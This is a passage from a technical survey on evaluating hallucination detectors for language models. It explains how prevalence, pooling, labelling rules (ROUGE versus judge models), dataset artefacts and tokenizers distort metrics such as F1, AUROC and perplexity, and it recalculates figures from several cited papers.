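$$P = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2\pi t}{\pi + \pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 80% of hallucinated texts ($t = 0.80$) and 20% of correct ones ($f = 0.20$). If half of 1,000 texts are hallucinated, it flags 400 of them along with 100 correct texts, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80. If only 100 are hallucinated, it flags 80 of those and 180 of the 900 correct texts. Precision falls to 0.31 and F1 to 0.44. Balanced accuracy is 0.80 in both cases because it depends only on $t$ and $f$.

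A program that flags everything has $t = f = 1$ and therefore an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. At 70% prevalence that is 0.82, higher than the detector above gets at 50% prevalence, although the program's balanced accuracy is only 0.50. The Brier score also depends on prevalence. A program that always predicts the prevalence scores $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 when half of the texts are hallucinated but only 0.09 when a tenth are.

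CH-Wang and colleagues include an "optimized coin" as a useful safeguard. It flags responses at random with a probability tuned on validation data. The table gives F1 on their three tasks. The second row is calculated from the formula using the prevalence in the full datasets, so it differs slightly from results on the test sets.

| | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
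| Prevalence | 28% | 70% | 54% |
| Flagging everything | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Optimized coin | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT as judge | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| FActScore | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

FActScore beats the coin baseline by only 0.01 on dialogue, where it reaches 0.80, but by 0.18 on news, where it reaches 0.61. The small margin on dialogue doesn't prove that its scores are useless there, because CH-Wang and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1 on validation data. When hallucinations are common, a weak detector maximises F1 by flagging nearly everything.

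### Rebuilding the counts from a published table

Ren and colleagues publish enough to recover the four counts in each model's confusion matrix. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of 800 query-response pairs, or 31.4%. Qwen-3-32B's recall of 64.54% gives 162 true positives, and its precision of 63.28% means it flagged 256 pairs, 94 of them wrongly. The same calculation for Gemma-3-27B gives 181 true positives and 155 false positives. The true and false positive rates are 0.645 and 0.171 for Qwen, and 0.721 and 0.282 for Gemma. These rates can be used to calculate F1 at any other prevalence.

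| | Qwen-3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at 10% prevalence | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| F1 at 31.4%, as published | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| F1 at 50% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.72 |

Qwen leads until prevalence reaches about 44%, after which Gemma leads. The gaps near that point are small for a test with 800 pairs, so the reversal reflects F1's dependence on prevalence more than a difference between the two models. The calculation also assumes that $t$ and $f$ stay the same, which is doubtful if prevalence rises because the questions have changed. In Ren and colleagues' data, 60% of the responses about mathematics and numbers contain hallucinations, and a judge may miss those more often than errors in ordinary conversation.

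F1 ignores true negatives, so it also depends on which class the detector is supposed to find. Qwen's verdicts have an F1 of 0.64 for finding hallucinated responses but 0.83 for finding correct ones. A detector with a low F1 can still be informative. Mistral-7B flags so few responses that its F1 is only 0.38, below the 0.48 from flagging everything, but 62% of its flags are right, about twice the prevalence of hallucinations, and its balanced accuracy is 0.60.

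Calculating the false positive rate $f$ from precision and recall also requires the prevalence. If precision and recall are both 0.80, $f$ is 20% at 50% prevalence but only 2.2% at 10%. An F1 of 0.80 therefore requires a much better detector at 10% prevalence than at 50%.

### Average precision and rare hallucinations

Average precision covers all thresholds, as AUROC does, but it still depends on prevalence. In the first section's AUROC example, three hallucinated texts scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct ones scored 0.55 and 0.2, which gives an AUROC of 0.83 and an average precision of 0.92. With ten copies of each correct text, the prevalence would drop from 60% to 13%. The AUROC would still be 0.83, but the average precision would fall to 0.74, because ten correct texts, rather than one, would rank above the lowest-scoring hallucinated text.

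Random scores give an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) about equal to the prevalence of hallucinations, so an AUPRC means little without the prevalence. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests a detector called RadFlag on several models that answer questions about medical images. RadFlag's AUPRC is 0.73 on MedGemma-4B, which hallucinated in 76.5% of its answers, and 0.39 on Lingshu-32B, which hallucinated in 44.1%. Both values are below those for random scores, and although RadFlag's AUPRC is higher on MedGemma-4B, its AUROC is lower there (0.37 against 0.45). The benchmark accordingly treats AUPRC as comparable between detectors on the same model, where they share the same labels.

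Researchers disagree about which metric to prefer when hallucinations are rare. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tests detectors that look for the first token of each hallucinated passage, with a prevalence of 2.4%. One detector has an AUROC of 0.900 and a precision-recall area of 0.330. The paper says AUROC may be too optimistic in such cases and uses the precision-recall area as its main metric. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects that criticism, arguing that the two metrics measure different things.

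The second position is mathematically right, since 0.900 correctly measures how often the detector ranks a hallucinated token above a non-hallucinated one. But a person checking the flags needs to know the precision. At 2.4% prevalence, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% would have a precision of 0.09, or about ten false alarms for every real hallucination it flags. AUROC doesn't show that workload, so a paper about rare errors should report both areas and the prevalence.

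### Verdicts, scores and thresholds

Some judge models return only "yes" or "no". Their AUROC follows from a formula for tied scores, which *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) gives for any number of groups. With two groups, a random hallucinated text outranks a random correct one if the judge flags only the first, which has probability $t(1-f)$. If the judge treats both texts alike, the pair is a tie and counts half:

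$$\text{AUROC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac12\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \frac{t+1-f}{2}.$$

The AUROC of a judge that gives only binary verdicts equals its balanced accuracy, so a judge with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% gets 0.80. A graded detector with the same rates at one threshold has an AUROC of 0.88 if its scores for hallucinated and correct texts follow two normal distributions with equal spread. The two are equally good at that threshold, and the gap of 0.08 comes from the graded detector's ability to rank texts that the judge treats as ties. This ability is useful if users set their own thresholds. If they need only one verdict, it is fairer to compare balanced accuracies at thresholds chosen in advance or at equal false positive rates.

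One F1 value is not enough to calculate an AUROC. At 50% prevalence, a detector has an F1 of 0.80 if its true positive rate $t$ is 80% and its false positive rate $f$ is 20%, but also if it catches every hallucination and flags half of the correct texts, or catches two thirds of hallucinations and flags no correct texts. The balanced accuracies in these three cases are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.83. Even known values of $t$ and $f$ describe only one threshold, so the AUROC could be anywhere from $t(1-f)$ to $1-f(1-t)$, which is 0.64 to 0.96 for the first detector. The lower limit applies if the detector ranks texts as badly as possible on both sides of the threshold, and the upper limit if it ranks them as well as possible. An AUROC cannot be converted to an F1 either, because it does not specify a threshold.

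An F1 score also depends on how the researchers chose the threshold. Suppose a detector gives random scores to three hallucinated and three correct texts. Flagging the three texts with the highest scores gives an average F1 of 0.50. If the researchers instead try every threshold and report the best F1 on those same texts, the average rises to 0.75. Part of that gain comes from fitting chance patterns, which matters less in larger test sets. The rest remains at any size, because one possible threshold flags every text. If 70% of the texts are hallucinated, that threshold gives an F1 of 0.82, so the best F1 on the test data cannot be lower. CH-Wang and colleagues avoid fitting chance patterns in the test data by choosing the threshold on separate data. Accounting for the effect of flagging everything still requires a trivial baseline, such as their coin.

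### Pooled and within-dataset AUROC

AUROC does not depend on prevalence if the texts within each class stay the same, but combining datasets changes those texts. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits a pooled AUROC into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of hallucinated-correct pairs in which both texts come from the same group. Bulut's groups are mathematics problems, but the formula also works when the groups are datasets.

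Suppose a hard dataset has 8 hallucinated answers and 2 correct ones, and an easy dataset has 2 hallucinated answers and 8 correct ones. Detector A scores hallucinated answers 0.5 and correct answers 0.3 in the hard set, and hallucinated answers 0.9 and correct answers 0.7 in the easy set, so it ranks every hallucinated answer above every correct one within each set. Detector B, from the earlier pooling example, gives every answer in the hard set 0.8 and every answer in the easy set 0.2.

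| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC within each dataset | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.36 | 0.80 |

Of the 100 pairs in the pool, 64 compare a hallucinated answer from the hard set with a correct one from the easy set. A gets all of these wrong and B gets all of them right. In only 32 pairs do both answers come from the same dataset, so A's perfect ranking of those pairs does little to raise its pooled score.

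Bulut found a similar pattern with a published probe that reads hidden states early in a solution and predicts whether the solution will be correct. In a close reconstruction, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens, but this fell to 0.496, about chance, when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. The probe was apparently detecting hard problems rather than failing attempts. A test with one answer per question has no pairs from the same question ($\lambda = 0$), so it cannot separate these two abilities. Bulut's probe predicts success at mathematics, but a hallucination detector could also score higher by detecting difficult questions.

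The choice between pooling and averaging changes which detector scores higher in *HalluScan*. Self-evaluation leads self-consistency by 0.688 to 0.638 on the pooled responses, while self-consistency leads by 0.686 to 0.627 when each combination of generator and question set counts equally. The second gap is not statistically significant. *HalluScan* attributes the reversal to self-consistency's AUROC of 0.932 on commonsense questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were hallucinated. But that figure is pooled over four generators. Three made no errors on these questions, so all five hallucinations must have come from SmolLM2-1.7B, on which self-consistency scores 0.778. This lower figure is the only commonsense score in the average, and self-consistency would still lead without it, so the commonsense result can't fully explain the reversal.

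As the example above shows, a detector that wins on every dataset may not win on the pool. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) proves that checking small combinations of datasets is not enough either. One construction uses three groups of texts, with half the texts in each group hallucinated. Detector A ranks texts perfectly within each group, but its ranking of texts from different groups depends only on which groups they come from. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the pool, A's AUROC is $\frac12 + \frac12\sum_g q_g^2$. Detector B's AUROC is 0.708 on every mixture. A wins on each group alone (1.00) and on every mixture of two groups (at least 0.75), but loses on an equal mixture of all three (0.667).

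They then compared 35 uncertainty methods (595 pairs) on 11,019 saved answers that Stability AI's model Stable LM 2 12B gave to questions from four datasets. On held-out data, in 66 pairs one method beat the other on all four datasets but lost to it on some mixture of them. Such a mixture need not resemble real use, and the researchers do not claim that it does. When they ranked each method's scores within each dataset to put them on a common scale, all 66 reversals disappeared. This ranking also removes any information the scores held about which dataset was riskier.

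Both metrics are valid, but they suit different uses. Movahhedrad and colleagues recommend the average when texts are ranked only within a task, and the pooled value when one score ranks texts across tasks. A's inconsistent scales would be a defect for a user who applies one threshold to mixed questions.

### Scores for responses, spans and characters

A score's meaning depends on the unit of text, even when the metric has the same name. In CH-Wang and colleagues' restaurant descriptions, a coin-flip baseline has an F1 of 0.71 for whole responses but 0.13 for spans, the marked passages within them. The best probe scores 0.90 on responses and 0.56 on spans, so it beats the baseline by 0.19 on responses and by 0.43 on spans. The two F1 formulas also differ, because the span version gives partial credit for overlap.

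Span metrics differ in how they score boundary mismatches. Suppose an annotator marks "in Berlin in 1962" as false and a detector marks only "1962". Exact-span F1, which requires identical boundaries, is 0. Character F1 compares the marked characters. All 4 characters the detector marked are correct, but the annotator marked 17, so the score is 0.38. Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1. Its precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely within a reference span, and its recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span. The example scores 1. If the detector had marked the long phrase and the annotator only the year, character F1 would still be 0.38, but Span Coverage F1 would be 0.

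Belikova and Rykov measured how much these rules matter on the English test data of Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark that keeps each annotator's spans. The data contains 154 examples and 1,665 individual annotators' sets of spans. For each example, they treated one annotator's spans as a detector's predictions and built a reference from the other annotators' spans. The majority reference contains the characters that most of the others marked. The union reference contains every character that any of them marked, so it is usually longer.

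| Metric | Majority reference | Union reference | One character per span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

The first two columns use the same predictions, but changing the reference cuts exact-span F1 by three quarters and nearly doubles Span Coverage F1. Longer references rarely match a person's boundaries exactly, but they often contain the person's whole span. These predictions came from people doing the annotation task, so a detector with an exact-span F1 of 0.29 against the majority reference would match it about as well as one more annotator.

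In the last column, a stress test, the prediction is a single character inside each reference span. These predictions cover 3.1% of the marked characters on average but get a perfect Span Coverage F1. A detector could exploit this by marking very little, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the metric with one that measures overlap. No formula converts one span metric into another, because each depends on where the boundaries fall in every example.

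### What a paper must publish

The table lists what other researchers can calculate from the results a paper gives.

| Published | Can be calculated | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | nothing further | precision, recall, AUROC |
| AUROC alone | nothing at a particular threshold | precision, recall, F1 |
| Precision and recall | F1 | false positive rate, balanced accuracy |
| Precision, recall and prevalence, or the four counts | balanced accuracy, and F1 at another prevalence if $t$ and $f$ hold | results at other thresholds, AUROC of a graded score |
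| Score and label for every text | all of these metrics, including the Brier score if the scores are probabilities | results under different labels |

The four counts fit in one line of a table and let readers estimate the sampling error. Scores for each text are more useful with the dataset, question and generator attached, because readers can then split a pooled AUROC into its parts. For spans, researchers need the character positions of every prediction and of each annotator's marks, not only the merged reference. Publishing this much is practical. The maintainers of the LM-Polygraph benchmark released the scores and labels for every answer, so Movahhedrad and colleagues could make their 595 comparisons of uncertainty methods without running a language model.

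## Labels and dataset artefacts that distort the ranking

Every metric in the previous section treats the labels as correct and the test set as a fair sample of the problem. If either assumption fails, a detector can score well without detecting hallucinations. It may instead respond to answer length, task type or the way researchers built the dataset, and it will score well whenever that feature correlates with the label.

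### How word overlap and judge models label answers

Each new generator writes new answers, and people rarely have time to label them all. Researchers therefore often label answers automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer, commonly using ROUGE-L, a measure of summary quality. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and the score is their F1. Researchers typically count answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinated.

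*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of word-overlap scores mislabelling answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so only one of the answer's 12 words matches. The F1 score is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer is labelled a hallucination. In another case, the model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". That wrong answer scores 0.50 and is labelled correct.

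The first error is systematic. If the reference is one word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, the score is $2/(n+1)$, which is below 0.3 for every answer of six words or more. Correct answers can then get different labels only because their lengths differ.

A judge model can avoid this by comparing meanings. In *The Illusion of Progress*, GPT-4o-mini receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Refusals count as hallucinations. A judge also makes mistakes, and its verdicts can change when its provider updates it.

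### The same detectors under two sets of labels

*The Illusion of Progress* scored the same detectors against both kinds of label. The answers came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three question-answering datasets with 3,610 to 4,150 questions each. The table shows AUROC for Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, with no example answers in the prompt. EigenScore and eRank both measure how widely a model's hidden states are spread, but EigenScore measures this across several samples.

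| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy moves from fifth place to first, and response length from first to fifth. The paper reports drops of 45.9% for perplexity and 30.4% for EigenScore, each relative to the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE score, the drops are 31% and 23%. The margin above 0.5 may be more informative. For perplexity, it shrinks by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

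These drops are among the largest in the experiment, and some scores rose. For example, semantic entropy's score on Llama's TriviaQA answers rose from 0.769 to 0.832. When the prompt included five short example answers, perplexity's score on Llama averaged 0.783 with ROUGE labels and 0.784 with judge labels. The examples make the answers closer in form to the references, so ROUGE mislabels fewer of them. Changing the prompt can therefore alter the ranking solely through its effect on the labels.

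Three people labelled 200 answers on which ROUGE and the judge had disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799. Their labels matched the judge's much more closely than ROUGE's, but the reported recalls don't fit a sample made up only of disagreements. If two yes-or-no labels disagree on every answer, exactly one of them is right about each hallucination, so the two recalls must add up to 1. The paper reports 0.957 for both. Either the sample included answers on which the two agreed, or the table has an error. Even with correct figures, a sample of disagreements would not show how accurate the judge is on ordinary answers. The arithmetic of ROUGE on short references is a stronger argument against using ROUGE.

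### How strong simple length rules are

Length is still a useful signal with judge labels, though a weaker one. *The Illusion of Progress* put example answers in the prompt and compared detectors with three rules based on the length of one answer, the average length of several samples and the spread of their lengths. On Llama, the spread rule averaged 0.751 over the three datasets, slightly above EigenScore (about 0.747) but below semantic entropy (0.773). On Mistral, the average-length rule scored 0.713, between EigenScore (0.694) and semantic entropy (0.732).

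Length can rival some detectors, but semantic entropy beat it on average for both generators. The comparison also uses the best of three length rules, chosen after seeing the results. The best rule on Llama, the spread of lengths, scored 0.610 on Mistral, lower than every other method in the comparison.

Some of the more complex detectors may mostly measure length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. In a separate test, repeating the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers four times raised the AUROC under ROUGE labels from 0.852 to 0.964, although repetition adds no facts.

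### Why some label errors raise a detector's score

Wrong labels do not always help a detector. Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts labelled hallucinated that are really correct, and $\beta$ the share of texts labelled correct that are really hallucinated. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac12 + (1-\alpha-\beta)\left(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right).$$

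Errors of this kind pull all detectors' scores towards 0.5 but don't change their ranking, as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1. With $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\beta = 0$, a perfect detector scores 0.83 and a useless one still scores 0.50.

Errors that go along with a detector's scores have a different effect. Take 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, with half of each group long and half short. Length is useless here, with an AUROC of 0.50. Now suppose the labelling rule wrongly marks all 25 long correct answers as hallucinated. Of the 75 answers labelled hallucinated, 50 are long, while the 25 labelled correct are all short. The AUROC of length becomes

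$$\frac{50}{75} + \frac12\cdot\frac{25}{75} = 0.83,$$

exactly what a perfect detector gets with these labels. The error rate in this example is realistic. ROUGE accepted 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers in the table above, while the judge accepted 39.0%. Going by the judge, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE labelled hallucinated were correct.

Replacing ROUGE with a judge model as the source of labels removes the advantage for detectors that track response length, but may create one for detectors that are themselves judge models. If the labelling judge and the detector are related models, both may mark the same fluent falsehoods as correct, and each shared mistake counts as a success for the detector.

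### Agreement with human judgement

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested how well several automatic measures of hallucination match human labels on dialogue and question answering. GPT-4 as a judge was the most consistent, with a weighted F1 (an average over both classes) of 0.66 to 0.84 across five datasets, where random verdicts would get 0.50 to 0.56. Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on three dialogue datasets from one benchmark but only 0.49 on dialogue from another, HaluEval. Good agreement with human labels on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a measure can supply reliable labels for another.

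Skewed labels can also make a poor measure look good. On two of the dialogue sets, two measures flagged every response as hallucinated. Most of the responses were hallucinated, so the two measures' correct verdicts overlapped heavily with those of GPT-4 and Critic. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a mirage. Agreement therefore needs a correction for chance, or at least a comparison with a baseline that flags every response.

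### Which errors the labels count

Even accurate labels can favour one type of detector if they group different errors together, for example by counting refusals as hallucinations. In the experiment with two sets of labels, Llama refused to answer 692 of the NQ-Open questions when the prompt included example answers, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled hallucinated in that setting. An "I don't know" contains nothing false, but a detector that measures uncertainty will probably flag it, and the flag is scored as a correct detection.

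Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that hallucination should mean only confident error. They audited 91 papers and found that 35% define it that way. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

They then took the questions that two models had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. They labelled an error a "semantic illusion" if any variant produced the right answer, "expressed uncertainty" if every variant failed and at least one response expressed uncertainty, and a "confabulation" if every variant produced a confident wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" differently, for answers that change with the random seed. About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly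 stable labels.

The table gives averages for seven uncertainty-based detectors. In the lower two rows, one of the instructions used for sorting also allowed the model to answer "I don't know".

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only instructions: mean score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Answer-only instructions: missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| "I don't know" allowed: mean score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
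| "I don't know" allowed: missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Kim and colleagues go further than the data when they conclude that these detectors mostly respond to expressed uncertainty, which the researchers do not regard as hallucination. When the prompt invited the model to admit ignorance, the share of errors labelled "expressed uncertainty" rose from 2% to 32%, but the detectors saw only the original question. By the published definitions, the model had answered that question confidently and wrongly in nearly all of the added cases, so flagging them is correct under the usual definition of hallucination. Mean scores also vary widely between detectors, with standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3. A safer conclusion is that uncertainty-based detectors do better on questions where the model can recognise its own ignorance, so their ranking depends on how many such questions the test contains.

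### When the text gives the label away

The way researchers build a dataset can also reveal the labels. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, with Llama-3.3-70B as the main model and a smaller comparison on 11 others. It reports that in four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. It calls the other two "live-generation" data because a model wrote its answers freely and they were labelled afterwards.

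They used a text-only control to see how much the wording reveals. It represents each answer by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and measures the similarity between the hallucinated answer and the reference. It has no access to the model's hidden states or probabilities. A detector gets a warning mark if its AUROC is less than 0.05 above the control's.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
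|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.77 | not applicable |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probe, which reads the differences between layers. On HaluEval, where both answers are in the prompt, it leads SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's probe, by 0.42. On the two live-generation datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, the two probes perform almost equally. When the researchers reran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers that the model wrote itself, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The rerun is better evidence of an artefact than the control's high score, because it changes how the answers are produced but takes the questions from the same source.

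The control's printed formula gives one value for each pair of answers, so it cannot rank the two answers in a pair. If the program instead compared each answer with the reference, a correct answer copied from the reference would match it perfectly, and a high AUROC would be almost guaranteed. A stricter control would train a simple word-based classifier on the answers alone.

The researchers also ran permutation tests, shuffling the test labels 30 times and recomputing the AUROC. The shuffled averages were all close to 0.50, as expected by chance. This makes some errors in the evaluation less likely, but it can't reveal an artefact, because shuffling also breaks the link between wording and label. One method with an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval had a shuffled average of 0.500, and the researchers still classified its result as an artefact.

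PARALLAX contradicts itself in places. It says that all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main results include scores of 0.78 and 0.39. It reports a control score of about 0.50 on live-generation data in one place and 0.77 on HaluBench in another. If the second figure is right, wording partly reveals the label on HaluBench too, and the 0.91 for both probes may be partly an artefact. The finding that artefacts can inflate scores still holds, but the exact ceiling for artefact-free detection is unreliable.

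### A shortcut in RAGTruth

RAGTruth's hallucinations are natural errors marked by human annotators, but detectors can still use the type of task as a shortcut. The dataset combines question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the descriptions contain far more hallucinations than the answers or summaries. Its "naïve classifier" flags every description and nothing else, without looking at the response.

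The published rates for Llama-2 7B are consistent with a test set of 150 responses per task, with 123 hallucinated descriptions, 52 hallucinated answers and 51 hallucinated summaries. On that test set, the naïve classifier would flag 123 of 226 hallucinated responses (54.4%) and 27 of 224 correct ones (12.1%). The formula for yes-or-no verdicts then gives an AUROC of $(0.544 + 1 - 0.121)/2 = 0.712$, which matches the published value.

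That score is close to those of the leading detectors. SAPLMA scored 0.704, and the token-level version of ReDeEP, which looks for answers in which the model relied on its stored knowledge instead of the supplied text, scored 0.733. ReDeEP's AUROC on the separate tasks was 0.636 for question answering, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for descriptions, all well below its overall figure. This is the pooling effect from the previous section. A simple classifier could recognise the structured-data prompts perfectly from the model's hidden states, so a learned detector could easily use the same shortcut.

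These results remove most of the evidence that ReDeEP detects hallucinations in this data, though they do not prove that it uses the shortcut for every decision. They also affect the ranking. An ordinary linear probe beat ReDeEP on each of the three tasks, with AUROCs between 0.638 and 0.690.

### Failure on other datasets

If detectors learn features of one dataset, they should do badly on another. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five methods on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, where the AUROCs were between 0.485 and 0.552. ReDeEP needs no training in the usual sense, but it has settings to tune. On a third dataset, Dolly, it scored 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

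The SQuAD test also used a different label source. People had labelled RAGTruth, but Llama-3 70B labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. Some of the failure may therefore come from a different definition of error.

Some detectors do work on new data. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) presents the Latent Critic, a small trained add-on that checks the commands an AI agent sends to other software. A command counts as hallucinated if the model fills in a detail that the user never gave. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the AUROC was 0.966 on test tasks like those in training and 0.925 on tasks from another collection. With Llama-xLAM-2-8B, it fell from 0.926 to 0.649, so the same method can transfer well with one model and poorly with another. The narrow definition of hallucination, which is the same in both collections, may have helped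 where the transfer succeeded.

### Natural, induced and synthetic errors

The origin of the errors affects which shortcuts are likely.

| Origin | Example | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | RAGTruth, where models made errors while doing ordinary tasks | some tasks have far more errors than others |
| Induced | the Latent Critic data, where a simulated user holds back details | the conversation shows signs of the setup, such as few replies from the user |
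| Synthetic | HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers | the false answers have a different style or wording |

Synthetic errors carry the greatest risk of artefacts, because the same process creates both the error and the label. The generator makes induced errors itself, so their style is more natural, but the condition that provokes them may be easy to recognise. In the Latent Critic data, the labels come from a hidden list of the details the simulated user has revealed. These labels agreed with human checks 89% of the time, and an annotator corrected all the test labels. If short conversations are linked to missing details, correcting the labels would not remove that link.

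Natural errors avoid both problems, but researchers can't control how often they occur. RAGTruth's shortcut exists because some tasks really are harder for the models. That particular shortcut disappears within a single task, so natural data with separate results for each task is the best of these options.

### What controls and stratification rule out

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing each detector with naïve classifiers and simple linear probes, and tuning it on one dataset before testing it on another. A naïve classifier shows how well a shortcut, such as length or task type, predicts the labels by itself. If the shortcut reaches an AUROC of 0.71, a detector's 0.73 is weak evidence that it recognises hallucinations, although the detector may still be using different information. Stratification tests this directly by calculating the detector's AUROC separately for texts that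 share the feature.

Suppose a test set has four length bands of 100 texts each, with hallucination prevalences of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% from shortest to longest. A detector that scores texts only by their band, with longer bands scored higher, has an AUROC of 0.63 on the pooled texts and 0.50 within every band. If another detector has an AUROC of 0.85 within every band, differences in length between the bands cannot explain that score.

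Stratifying by length leaves other explanations open. Length still varies within each band, particularly the longest, and topic, task or style may predict the labels at any length. Stratifying also does not correct wrong labels. With ROUGE labels, the longest band may contain no texts labelled correct, so its AUROC would be undefined. Longer texts may also have more errors because they make more statements. Length is then a real warning sign, and a user looking for risky texts may want to keep it.

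Small bands are also noisy. The Latent Critic's main test set has 303 commands, about 35% of them hallucinated in the relevant sense. On a quarter of that set, random guessing would produce an AUROC between about 0.36 and 0.64 in 95% of samples, so a drop in one band may be due to chance.

### From short answers to explanations

Most of this evidence comes from question answering, where a short reference is enough to decide whether an answer is right. Word overlap is likely to do worse on explanations. If the reference is "Earth's tilt causes the seasons" and the model writes "Earth's distance causes the seasons", four of the five words match, so the false explanation gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.80 and is labelled correct. Explanations are also harder for a judge model, because a correct one can differ from the reference in its steps as well as its wording.

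People also seem to agree less about explanations than about short answers, for which the kappa above was 0.799, though the available figures measure different things. Zhu and colleagues' two raters agreed 75% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.50 if each found overreach half the time, but only 0.22 if each found it 80% of the time. In Recchia and colleagues' data on faulty programming arguments, descriptions of the fault matched even less often, at 26.4%, but describing the same fault is a stricter test than agreeing that one exists.

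If such disagreement means that 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, then under the formula for label errors unrelated to the detectors' scores, a perfect detector scores 0.80 and a true gap of 0.10 between two detectors shrinks to 0.06. A larger test set can make that gap easier to detect but cannot restore its size. If annotators tend to forgive fluent or detailed explanations, the label errors are related to the detectors' scores, and a judge model with the same preference gains an advantage.

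Detectors can also judge explanations by their final verdict alone, a shortcut that short answers do not offer. Recchia and colleagues' 648 programming arguments with the right verdict include 323 faulty ones. Suppose a test set paired each of the 648 with an argument for the wrong verdict, and labelled all the added arguments as faulty. A detector that checked only the verdict would catch 648 of the 971 faulty arguments with no false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.83. Among the arguments with the right verdict, its AUROC would be 0.50.

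## How tokenizers, internal signals and model versions change the result

The ranking of detectors can change with the language model they are run on, even when the questions, labelling rule and metric stay the same. Many detectors use a model's token probabilities or hidden states, both of which depend on features of the model unrelated to hallucination. Models also change over time, sometimes without notice.

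### The same sentence in four tokens or six

Suppose two models both give a sentence a total log-probability of −6, so each considers it equally likely (a probability of about 0.0025). The first model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, divides the sentence into 4 tokens, and the second model's tokenizer divides it into 6. For $N$ tokens with probabilities $p_j$, perplexity is

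$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p_j\right).$$

The first model gives the sentence a perplexity of $e^{6/4} = 4.48$, and the second gives it $e^{6/6} = 2.72$. A detector that flags perplexities above 3 would flag the sentence only with the first model.

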